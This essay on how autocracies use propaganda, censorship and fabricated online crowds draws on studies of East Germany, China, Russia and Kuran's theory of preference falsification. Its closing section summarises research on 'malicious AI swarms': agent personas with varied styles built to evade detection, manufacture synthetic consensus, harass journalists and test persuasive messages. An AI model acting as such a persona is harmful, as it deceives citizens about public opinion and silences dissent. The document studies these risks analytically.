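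People's actions fit this pattern too. People who applied to leave East Germany risked losing their jobs, so applying suggested serious discontent. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district with no western television reception had about 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year, while those with at least partial reception had fewer than 3.

The authorities eventually noticed. In the 1960s, party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. Two decades later, residents of a town called Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and the postal department ordered them to remove it. The mayor and local party officials sided with the residents, reporting that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. These officials had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep a popular dish, but reports like theirs evidently impressed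 the party leadership, which lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

These findings seem to contradict those from Russia, where an independent channel reduced the government's vote, but the audiences were probably using television differently. NTV covered an election campaign, and its viewers could vote a few days later based on what they had heard. East Germans mostly watched for fun and had no real vote to cast. Chen and Yang's students in Beijing also used their access past the firewall for entertainment until someone paid them to look at the news. Access to a freer country's media can even help an autocracy if it mainly relieves boredom.

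This contentment did not keep the regime in power. In the same survey, about two-thirds of these young people largely or fully agreed that those in power governed in ways consistent with their own views, yet the Berlin Wall fell nine months after the last questionnaires came in. Some respondents may have only pretended to agree, even though the researchers used unmarked forms and a sealed urn. Others may have been fairly satisfied with the government but unwilling to defend it. In a later article, summarised by the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011), Kern compared similar counties with and without western television. He found no support for the common belief that western television brought the regime down by spreading word of the protests.

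### What schools can do

Schools have some advantages over television as a means of persuasion. Pupils cannot choose what they are taught, they have to learn it well enough to pass an exam, and they have fewer settled opinions than adults. Schooling is also the main way a regime can pass its beliefs to the next generation without relying on parents.

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether the textbooks did so. Two of the researchers, Yuyu Chen and David Yang, also ran the firewall experiment.

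The provinces switched to the new books in different years, so students of the same age at the same university had studied different versions. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students who started high school just before their province switched with those who started just after, then checked that difference against the difference between the same age groups in provinces that did not switch that year. This removes any change in opinion that affected a whole age group across the country.

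The books often had the effect the government wanted. Students who had used them thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. They also had different views of democracy, and Cantoni and colleagues report that they trusted government officials more. The evidence that the books changed students' behaviour was mixed. Similarly, uncensored news changed opinions in Beijing but did not lead more students to protest.

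Peking University students are not typical of Chinese pupils. They had done extremely well in entrance exams that the government had revised along with the textbooks, so they had presumably absorbed the books more thoroughly than most. But if highly educated people are harder to persuade, the effect on an average pupil could have been larger. The students were also surveyed only a few years after high school, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts into middle age.

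According to Huang and Chen, students who used the new books also knew more facts about Chinese political institutions. These facts may account for some of the persuasion, so part of the change may not have been indoctrination in the usual sense. If so, the belief might be fairly durable, because later experience would be less likely to contradict it. A belief that depends on a false claim about the economy is more vulnerable, because people can see evidence against it when they shop.

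In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to study Germans who grew up under the Nazis and were exposed to antisemitism in lessons, in the Hitler Youth and in the media. More than half a century later, these Germans were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed antisemites, meaning that they gave extreme answers to a series of questions about Jews. Their average views were also more negative.

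Age alone is unlikely to explain why this group was more antisemitic, because Germans born earlier, who had finished school before 1933, were less so. This suggests that the cause was what people experienced when they were young. Voigtländer and Voth cannot fully separate the effect of schooling from that of everything else that surrounded a child in those years.

This is the most troubling evidence on state persuasion, because the effect lasted without any help from the state. Some people kept believing what the Nazis had taught them, even though West German schools, courts and newspapers condemned it for most of those five decades.

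Although the share of committed antisemites was two to three times as high among Germans who grew up under Nazi rule, they were still a minority of that generation. The effect was again greatest where people were already receptive, in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Germans born after the war were much less antisemitic. Many of them were children of the generation raised under the Nazis, so whatever their parents passed on at home was not enough to keep the belief as strong once schools stopped teaching it.

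### How long East German attitudes lasted

Communist rule in East Germany lasted about four decades, far longer than the Nazi regime, and economists could study how attitudes changed after it ended. East and West Germans have lived under the same government since 1990, so any remaining difference in their political values might be a legacy of their years apart.

In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared East and West Germans' views on the role of the state, such as whether government or private provision should protect people from financial hardship. East Germans favoured state intervention and income redistribution more than West Germans did, even after accounting for the fact that they were poorer and stood to gain more from redistribution. The difference was greatest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism.

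The gap between East and West German preferences was also shrinking. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close completely in one to two generations at the pace they observed.

That forecast now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), by Mariia Bondar and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, returned to the question with data from 27 years after reunification. East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans did. The gap had narrowed, but the pace had slowed significantly. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also found signs that people born after reunification had inherited some of the difference from their parents.

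Propaganda is only one possible cause. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln say the effect could come from communist teaching in schools or from being used to a state that did a great deal, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of their 2005 paper by NBER, the American research organisation that issued it. Someone who had always had a guaranteed job and a state nursery might want to keep them without believing in communism. A government therefore cannot assume that persuasion alone would have had the same effect.

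East Germans also kept only part of what the regime had tried to teach them. They still favored an active state, as many people in democracies do, but they kept little loyalty to the ruling party, which won about 16% of the vote under a new name in the free election of March 1990. Values can outlast a regime, but the ones that last may be those that people find useful in their new circumstances, not those that would bring the old rulers back.

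This may also help explain why the children of East Germans inherited some of their parents' views, while antisemitism dropped sharply among Germans born after the war. East German parents could argue for generous pensions at home and vote for a respectable party that agreed, whereas open antisemitism after 1945 was shameful and could be a crime.

### A simple model of fading and renewal

An example with invented figures shows how persuasion and forgetting combine. Suppose state messages add two percentage points to a government's support each year, and a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each year. The accumulated shift in any year is then 0.9 times the previous year's, plus two points.

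The shift is 2 points in the first year, 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8 in the second, and about 13 after ten years. Growth slows because a tenth of the shift fades each year, and that loss grows as the shift does. At 20 points, the loss would be 2 points a year, as much as the new messages add, so the shift will never exceed 20 however long the government keeps broadcasting.

If the messages stop and the 20-point shift shrinks by 10% a year, it falls to 18 points after one year, about 7 after ten and about 2.4 after twenty.

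A government could try to do better by persuading people faster or by making the effect fade more slowly:

| Points added each year | Share that fades each year | Level at which the shift settles | Left 20 years after the messages stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 10% | 40 points | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 5% | 40 points | 14.3 points |

Doubling the yearly effect and halving the rate of fading raise the shift to the same level, but slower fading leaves about three times as much of it twenty years after the messages stop. For a ruler who wants beliefs to last, how persuasive a message is matters less than how slowly its effect fades. A large effect measured on the same day in a chatbot persuasion experiment is therefore weak evidence about either the full 20-point shift or the 2.4 points that remain after twenty years.

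Beliefs fade at different rates. If a tenth had faded each year, only about 6% of the original difference between East and West Germans would have remained after 27 years, and it would have kept shrinking by the same proportion. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the fading slowed, which suggests that some people change their minds quickly and others hardly at all. The Germans who kept Nazi beliefs for 50 years would belong to the second group. A campaign's effects on voters may fade much faster than a tenth a year, while something learned at the age of ten may last a lifetime.

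Even a belief that people hold for life dies with them unless someone has taught it to the next generation. Parents can do some of this without the state, as they seem to have done in eastern Germany, but there they passed on a weakened version of one part of the regime's outlook. To keep a whole ideology at full strength, a government would need schools and broadcasters to keep teaching it to each new generation.

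Beliefs that need constant renewal last only as long as the institution that renews them. Propaganda may help a regime survive and keep producing more of it, so the two can support each other for a long time. But propaganda alone cannot make a regime permanent, because a coup, a lost war or a reforming leader could stop the messages while most people still believed them. Nazi propaganda in schools and on the radio, for example, ended when the regime was defeated in war.

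## How much support for autocrats is pretended?

Some of the young East Germans who told state researchers they agreed with their rulers may have been hiding what they thought. People who only pretend to support a government make its censorship, broadcasts and schools look more persuasive than they are.

### Why people pretend

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" and built a theory of revolution on the idea. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that people who say what the powerful want to hear gain friends, jobs or safety but suffer the discomfort of lying. Kuran assumes that they ignore their own influence on who governs, since one person's stated opinion makes almost no difference. Dorota, the pharmacist with the president's portrait behind her counter, weighs what would happen to her if she took it down against how much she minds leaving it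 up, without considering whether taking it down would help to remove him.

Kuran puts this into symbols. Let *x* be Dorota's private preference, on a scale from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Let *S* be the share of people she expects to oppose the government openly. Her two choices then give her:

- F(*S*) + N(*x*) if she backs the opposition
- f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*) if she backs the government.

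F and f are the social gains from supporting each side, and each grows as its side gets bigger. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to her private one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each function equals the number in its brackets. Dorota joins the opposition once *S* + *x* reaches (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), which happens when *S* reaches 1 − *x*. If her private preference is 0.8, she joins when she expects 20% of people to be in open opposition. Kuran calls this point her threshold. If she comes to dislike the president more and *x* rises to 0.9, her threshold falls to 10%. If the government instead doubles the rewards for loyalty, her threshold rises to about 47%, even though her opinion of the president hasn't changed.

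### Ten people and their thresholds

Kuran's best-known illustration, from *Now out of Never* (1991), is a society of ten people. Each joins the open opposition once a given percentage of the group already has:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a group of ten, one person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so the opposition is 10%. The next two people would join only if it reached 20%, so they keep quiet, and so does everyone who needs a larger opposition. An outsider would conclude that the nine are loyal and that the lone opponent is a crank.

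Now suppose an official insults the second person, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins the first, which raises the opposition to 20%, enough for the third person to join. That makes 30%, enough for the fourth, and so on until nine people are in opposition. Only the last person, who would wait for everyone, holds out. Seven of the nine have gone from public loyalty to open opposition without changing their opinion of the government.

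If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the same insult would have produced only two opponents. The two societies look identical beforehand, even to the people living in them, because each person knows only their own threshold.

The example assumes that everyone can see how many have joined. A government can obscure that number by deleting news of protests or burying it under posts from fake accounts. If people see only half of the true opposition, the insult no longer starts a revolution, because one opponent is 10% of the group but looks like 5%, and the second person won't join until they see 10%.

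| Thresholds (%) | Share of the opposition that people see | Open opponents in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | all | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | all | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | all | 2 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | half | 1 |

The second and fourth rows describe people with the same private preferences. A regime can therefore survive by distorting people's view of what others think, even if it never persuades anyone.

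Hiding half of the opposition would even shrink an existing movement, if people went home whenever the opposition looked too small for them. Nine opponents would look like 45% of the group, so the four with thresholds of 50 or more would leave. The remaining five would look like 25%, so two more would leave, and the movement would eventually shrink to two members. But nobody could really hide half of a crowd that included almost the whole town, so this method works best early, while the opposition is still small.

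Kuran also proposed measuring a quiet country's "revolutionary potential", which is the size of the revolution that could happen minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. In two of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first. In one, people have to expect 50% opposition before it grows by itself to 80%, which gives a potential of 0.3. In the other, an expectation of just over 20% is enough for everyone to join the opposition, which gives 0.8.

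### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, which astonished experts, governments and protesters. *Now out of Never* gives three reasons why most people had submitted for so long. The authorities punished opponents, they required everyone else to show support, and hardly anyone knew how many others shared their dislike of the system. State propaganda reinforced dissenters' impression that they were alone.

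In the late 1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open discussion, and the many complaints that followed lowered people's thresholds for joining the opposition. Successful protests in one country then encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before. Small concessions led protesters to ask for more. Towards the end, people felt pressure to pretend to support the opposition instead, and communist officials went along with it even though some of them privately disliked it.

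Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of protest in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. The turnout at each march gave people who had stayed at home new information about how widespread the discontent was. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from what others do, Lohmann argued that this kind of cascade helps to explain the fall of the regime.

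Kuran had earlier collected evidence that insiders failed to foresee other revolutions. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

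Surprise alone does not prove the theory, though, since people can fail to foresee events for many reasons. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the theory is compatible with both a country that stays calm and one that revolts. Other accounts of 1989 also give the crowd a smaller role. *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* stresses Gorbachev's choices, including his determination to avoid violence in Eastern Europe. In *Uncivil Society*, the historians Stephen Kotkin and Jan Gross blame the bankruptcy of the communist ruling class.

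These explanations can be combined with Kuran's, because people's thresholds for protesting fall when they stop expecting soldiers to shoot. But if East Germans stayed quiet mainly because of Soviet tanks, learning what their neighbours really thought would have achieved little while the tanks were still a threat.

### Counting supporters without asking them

Kuran hoped that surveys would one day measure the gap between private and public preferences. But he pointed out that publishing evidence of great hidden discontent might start a revolution or alert the government in time to prevent one.

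The most common method today is the list experiment. In January 2015, researchers asked about 1,600 Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, without asking which. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three names: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The other half saw the same three names plus President Vladimir Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the second supported 1.92. Because the groups were random and only Putin's name differed between the lists, the difference of 0.81 suggests that 81% supported him.

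When interviewers asked Russians directly whether they supported Putin, 86% said they did, five points more than the estimate from indirect questioning. That gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Is Putin's popularity real?* that his support was largely genuine.

They repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, as the Russian government became more repressive, and the gap grew to about 20 points. That looks like a large increase in fear. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, had also run placebo lists, in which the extra name was someone Russians could safely like or dislike. They used Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, and Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until his death in 1982:

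| Survey | Name added to the list | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from the list | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev. Frye and colleagues think people undercount when a list gets longer, a problem known as artificial deflation. If the placebo gap measures this error, subtracting it from Putin's gap leaves roughly zero in 2015 and 2021, and about seven points in 2022. These remainders are very rough, because each list estimate could be off by nine or ten points either way, and the error may differ between politicians.

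The same problem appeared when the researchers replaced the other politicians on the list with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level". In June 2022, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they say they cannot be definitive. The Levada Center, the pollster they worked with, still recorded approval of 85 to 87% in 2024, according to the Russian news outlet iStories (2024). But some people may have disliked Putin and told nobody. In June 2022 only 43% of the people interviewers approached agreed to take part, and neither the direct question nor the list could measure the views of the rest.

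Some Russians may have hidden their support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities arrested in January 2021. That February, about 20% of Russians told interviewers that they supported him, and the lists gave estimates of 21% and 15%. If people undercounted Navalny on the lists as they undercounted Brezhnev, his real support must have been well above 20%.

### The Chinese Communist Party

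Similar experiments in China have produced much larger estimates of hidden opposition. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two online surveys from June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people whose age, sex, income and province matched the census. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% said the government worked for the people and 86% said they preferred China's system of government to any other they could think of.

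In the list experiments, an estimated 65 to 70% of respondents supported Xi, about 65% agreed that the government works for the people, and just over 50% preferred the system. These figures were on average 25 to 29 points lower than when people were asked directly. Of the people who said directly that they would not join a protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear of the consequences would keep them from protesting.

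Carter and colleagues call their estimates of support an upper bound because they suspect that some people worried about online surveillance and gave a safe answer even to the list question. They point out that support was highest for the statement that named Xi, where honesty was most dangerous, and lowest for the vaguer one about the system. But the direct answers followed the same order, so people may just have liked Xi more than the system.

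If the Russian problem also occurs in China, real support is higher, not lower, than the lists suggest. Carter and colleagues corrected for people who agree with every statement or with none, but their article describes no placebo list. Their lists consisted of statements, and Russian lists of that kind underestimated support for Castro by more than the entire gap found in China. But the Russian interviews were face to face, and Frye and colleagues mention an online experiment in Russia in which the list *overstated* support for Putin, so the Russian error can't simply be subtracted from the Chinese results.

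Carter and colleagues also write that Chinese citizens falsify their views nearly three times as much as Russians do. That comparison uses the 2015 Russian surveys. The gaps in later Russian surveys, taken at face value, were almost as large as the Chinese ones.

Other researchers have found quite different figures for China. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Jason Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results from several list experiments. Wenfang Tang found trust in the national government only four points lower than in direct answers. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that 66% had confidence in it, and Nicholson and Huang found 77% support for the central government and 67% for local government.

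Some of this variation comes from the design of the lists. Tang's lists included statements that an interviewer could check, such as attending a sports match once a week, which makes a list feel less anonymous. Carter and colleagues add that interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers. Robinson and Tannenberg's online sample was younger, richer and better educated than the country as a whole. Chen and Yang's list experiment with students in Beijing found hardly any gap, but it asked only about *complete* trust in the government.

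Carter and colleagues report that Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor combined 21 studies across countries and found that people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average. Artificial deflation could have raised that average too, if the underlying studies did not check for it.

A political shock can reveal pretence without a list experiment. *Lying or Believing?* (2016), by Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang, uses a national survey that was under way in 2006 when the Communist Party removed its leader in Shanghai. People in Shanghai expressed more support for the authorities after the purge than before it, but a measure that Jiang and Yang built from less sensitive questions showed their actual support falling. A purge gives people reasons both to think worse of the party and to praise it more, so this divergence is good evidence that people falsified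 their support, at least soon after the purge.

Even on the least favourable of these estimates, about half of Chinese respondents prefer their own system of government, so pretence cannot account for most of the support that autocrats report. Widespread hidden opposition also doesn't mean that a regime is about to fall. In Kuran's example, that depends on how people's thresholds are spaced, and a list experiment measures only private preferences, which partly determine those thresholds. The Chinese question about fear of protesting comes closer to measuring thresholds, but it doesn't measure how many others would have to protest before the fear went away.

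### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

A government that can survive on pretended support can benefit from propaganda that convinces no one. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen described an extreme case, Syria under Hafez al-Assad (1970–2000), in *Ambiguities of Domination*. Official speakers gave Assad many titles, including the country's "premier pharmacist". Few Syrians believed such things, and the authorities did not seem to need them to, as long as they behaved as if they revered him.

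The absurdity of the praise may even have helped the government, because someone who calls a former air force officer the nation's best pharmacist is plainly obeying, whereas they might mean a more plausible compliment. Everyone who hears it learns that the government can make people say ridiculous things in public, and that their neighbours are still complying.

Huang and Chen call this signalling. A government that can fill every newspaper, classroom and street with its slogans shows that it has money, organisation and loyal staff, and people may reasonably conclude that it could also deal with a protest. Huang tested the idea in 2015 with a survey of Chinese university students. Those who knew the official messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Cautious students may have studied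 the official line harder, so this correlation does not prove that the propaganda caused their caution.

Heavy-handed propaganda can discourage people from opposing a government even while making them like it less. In terms of the ten-person example, such propaganda raises people's thresholds more than their growing dislike lowers them.

Propaganda can also deter dissent by changing what people believe other citizens think. In an experiment reported in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026), participants watched videos about a law and could then give feedback on it. Before watching, they rated themselves more tolerant of opposition to the law than they thought other people were. Further analysis suggested that the videos worked largely by changing participants' beliefs about what others thought of the law and of people who spoke against it.

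### Why a ruler might want real belief

A government that depends on people pretending to support it takes a risk whenever it eases repression. Kuran writes that the old regimes in France and Iran had both recently done so before the revolutions of 1789 and 1979. The Shah gave the press more freedom and permitted open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to avoid appearing to give in to American pressure over human rights. Iranians welcomed these changes, which also made criticism safer, and each critic who spoke up showed others that they were not alone.

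The winners of a revolution have just seen how quickly apparent loyalty can disappear, and they have reason to suspect that some of their new supporters are pretending. Kuran thinks this is why revolutionary governments often turn on people who helped them to power. Iran's new rulers imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had marched against the Shah. They also tried to change what the rest believed, keeping the universities closed for two years while professors rewrote their courses to fit the government's idea of Islamic values.

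Pretence may turn into belief if it lasts long enough, an idea Kuran developed in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. According to Living Economics' summary, *Private Truths and Public Lies*, an idea that is "unthinkable" in public may eventually become "unthought". Dorota keeps her opinion of the president to herself, so her daughter may grow up without hearing a reason to object to him. Pretence would then be a slow form of preference shaping. In Eastern Europe, though, much private dislike survived four decades of compulsory praise.

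Apparent popularity can also produce real popularity more quickly. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues gave Russians different information about how popular Putin was. This changed how many supported him, and list experiments indicated that the change was genuine. The effect can help a ruler, but people who like him because he seems popular will stop liking him when he seems less so, which would make a collapse faster.

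A ruler would be much safer if citizens believed in him regardless of what others thought. In the simple version of Kuran's formula, someone with a private preference of 0 joins the opposition only when everyone else already has. In a society of ten such people, no insult, foreign example or lapse in policing could start a cascade, and the ruler could relax his control without fearing what people would say.

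## Do fabricated crowds work, and does AI make them better?

A ruler whose citizens don't believe in him can still try to convince each of them that the others do. One way is astroturfing, in which officials or contractors pose as ordinary people online. Researchers know a lot about how China does this because someone leaked a propaganda office's emails.

People in China call the writers of such posts the "50-cent party", after a rumour that the government pays them half a yuan (about eight American cents) for each one. Journalists, scholars and most internet users assumed that these writers spent their time arguing with the government's critics.

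### The emails from Zhanggong

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts analysed 2,341 of these emails in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). Workers had emailed copies of their posts to the office to prove they had done their assignments, so the researchers had 43,757 posts they knew were fabricated.

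Nearly all the posts came from more than 200 government offices, including the sports bureau, the tax bureau and the district court. King and colleagues found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents a post, or anything extra, and they guess that posting was part of the job. They also looked for bots and found none.

The writers hardly ever argued. In a random sample of 200 posts, not one disputed a critic's point or taunted a foreign country. About 80% of all posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, inspirational slogans or "I love China". About another 14% praised officials and policies without arguing with anyone.

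The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when families honour their dead. The festival has a history of protest, and the authorities had told local governments to be vigilant. Another burst followed riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang. At 5.30 that afternoon the district sent round an email about the riots, and by 8 pm it had reported to the city that its workers had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development.

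### From one district to the whole country

Zhanggong might have been unusual, or its workers might have sent in only their most cheerful posts. To check the second possibility, King and colleagues examined everything that 498 accounts from the emails had posted on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter.

They then looked for similar accounts that the emails didn't mention. Many of the known accounts were used almost entirely for fabricated posts. The researchers identified these by two criteria, that the account had commented on or forwarded something from the local government's Weibo page and that it had ten followers or fewer. They applied the same criteria to the rest of Zhanggong and to 100 randomly chosen counties elsewhere. For comparison, they also sampled posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party.

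| Posts examined | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions without argument | Factual reports | Arguments and taunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the leaked emails | 80% | 14% | very few | almost none |
| All posts by the leaked Weibo accounts | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Other suspected accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Suspected accounts in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |
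| Posts by people accused of being in the 50-cent party | 5% | 22% | 8% | 65% |

The last row suggests that Chinese internet users were looking for the wrong signs when they accused people of posting for the government. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank, and King and colleagues think it very unlikely that the people they could identify did so.

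As a further check, the researchers sent private messages to the owners of suspected accounts. Posing as ordinary users, they complimented a comment and asked whether the writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of the suspected posters who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government posters and 19% of ordinary users. The similarity between the first two figures supports the researchers' identification of the accounts, although only 6.5% of those contacted answered.

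King and colleagues used the archive to estimate how many such posts appear nationwide:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from a single year.
2. Zhanggong had 1,031 accounts that fitted the two rules, of which 202 were in the emails. Multiplying by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts for the district.
3. The district had about 290,000 internet users, so that is 0.53 posts for each of them.
4. Applying this rate to Jiangxi gives 10.65 million posts for the province.
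5. Dividing by the province's internet users and multiplying by China's 618 million gives 448 million posts a year.

The total is less exact than it looks, but "hundreds of millions" is a safe reading. Step 4 implies that Jiangxi had about 20 million internet users, while step 5 uses 14.7 million. If the rate stayed at 0.53 throughout, the national total would be about 328 million. King and colleagues don't give a margin of error, and they acknowledge that other parts of the state, such as the police, may run operations that work differently.

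Slightly more than half of these posts go on government websites. The other 212 million or so go on commercial sites, where they make up roughly one in 380 of the about 80 billion posts a year. The article gives one in 178, but that figure seems to include the posts on government sites. So few posts could hardly crowd out all others throughout the year, but thousands of them on one day might fill a local discussion.

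### Changing the subject

King and colleagues conclude that the government wants to distract people. Arguing with a critic tends to prolong the argument, while changing the subject may end it. This fits their earlier finding that censors tolerate much criticism but delete posts that could lead to street protests.

They are less sure of this motive than of what the posts contained. Officials with a quota to fill might also write "I love China" because it is quick and safe. But laziness alone wouldn't explain why the posts so often came just after unrest or just before dates when the authorities expected some.

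If the posts are meant to distract, they affect perceived opinion differently from the invented townspeople who praised the president to Dorota. A woman who scrolls past a thousand tributes to martyrs learns nothing about what her neighbours think of a riot, and may never find out that they are angry.

King and colleagues say they could not measure how distracting the posts were or how effective the strategy was overall. The emails record what workers produced, and the workers had a reason to produce posts whether or not anyone read them.

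### A Russian campaign and its audience

An American study comes closer to measuring an effect. During the 2016 presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

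Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in their feeds over eight months, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so most of the exposure was among people who already favoured Donald Trump, the candidate Russia was trying to help. In the last month of that period, the average user's feed contained 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

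People with more Russian posts in their feeds didn't change their views on eight political issues any differently from other people, and they didn't move towards Trump. The best estimate was that exposure lowered his vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The study was observational, so other differences between users could have hidden a small effect. It also left out other platforms and the hacking of politicians' email.

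Eady and colleagues measured private preferences and votes, but not how many other Americans people thought supported Trump. A fabricated crowd could change that belief without changing anyone's own vote. That belief may matter, because in the Russian experiment on Putin's popularity, telling people how popular he was changed how many of them supported him. But participants got that information from researchers and had to read it, whereas people can scroll past a fake comment without noticing it.

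A government can also delete competing posts at home, which Russia could not do on Twitter. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments about a hospital scandal criticise the government. To reduce the critical share to 10% with fake praise alone, officials would need to add 500 comments. If censors first delete 40 of the critical comments, officials need to add only 140. The American result is therefore good evidence that a foreign campaign can reach millions of people and change very little, but weaker evidence about a state that controls the site.

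### What AI adds

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI removes many of the limits on campaigns that people run by hand. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own) with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

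A large language model can write a post for almost nothing, but labour was never a great obstacle for China at home. If each of the 448 million posts took five minutes (a figure invented for illustration), the whole operation would need about 19,000 full-time workers. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese companies that sell this kind of service, reports that the Communist Youth League alone organises some 20 million part-time volunteers to comment online. Ohlberg expects AI to make more difference abroad, because these companies lack staff who know foreign languages well enough.

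Making posts easier to write doesn't bring them more readers either. Americans mostly came across the Russian posts when ordinary accounts they followed shared them, and 1% of the Russian accounts accounted for 89% of exposures. Ten times as many posts from accounts that nobody shared would have added very little exposure.

**Personas.** Platforms often catch fake accounts because the accounts behave alike, posting the same words at the same time. An AI model can give each account its own slang, interests and posting hours. Two simple rules were enough to find government accounts in Zhanggong, but they would have missed an account that talked about football for a year and gathered 300 followers before mentioning politics.

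An AI agent can answer every critic within seconds, at any hour. But if King and colleagues are right that arguing keeps attention on a subject, a government may not want instant replies unless the agents are much more persuasive than officials, as chatbots might be in one-to-one conversations. Harassment is a more obvious use. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or dissident in what looks like spontaneous public anger, until the target withdraws from public life.

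**Coordination.** People usually give more weight to twenty strangers who seem to have reached the same view separately than to one person who repeats it twenty times. A swarm's agents could join a parents' group, a football forum and a religious community, and give different reasons in each for the same opinion. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. They write that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence". This is plausible, but they don't test it on swarms, and they present the harms as conditional.

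**Testing.** Agents could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the best response. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of small tests. But if 2% of people respond to one version and 2.2% to another, by a standard calculation an operator would have to show each version to about 80,000 real people to reliably detect the difference. Only someone with a very large audience could run many tests like that, such as a government that controls a popular platform. These tests also mostly measure clicks, likes and replies, and people share things that amuse or annoy them without changing their minds.

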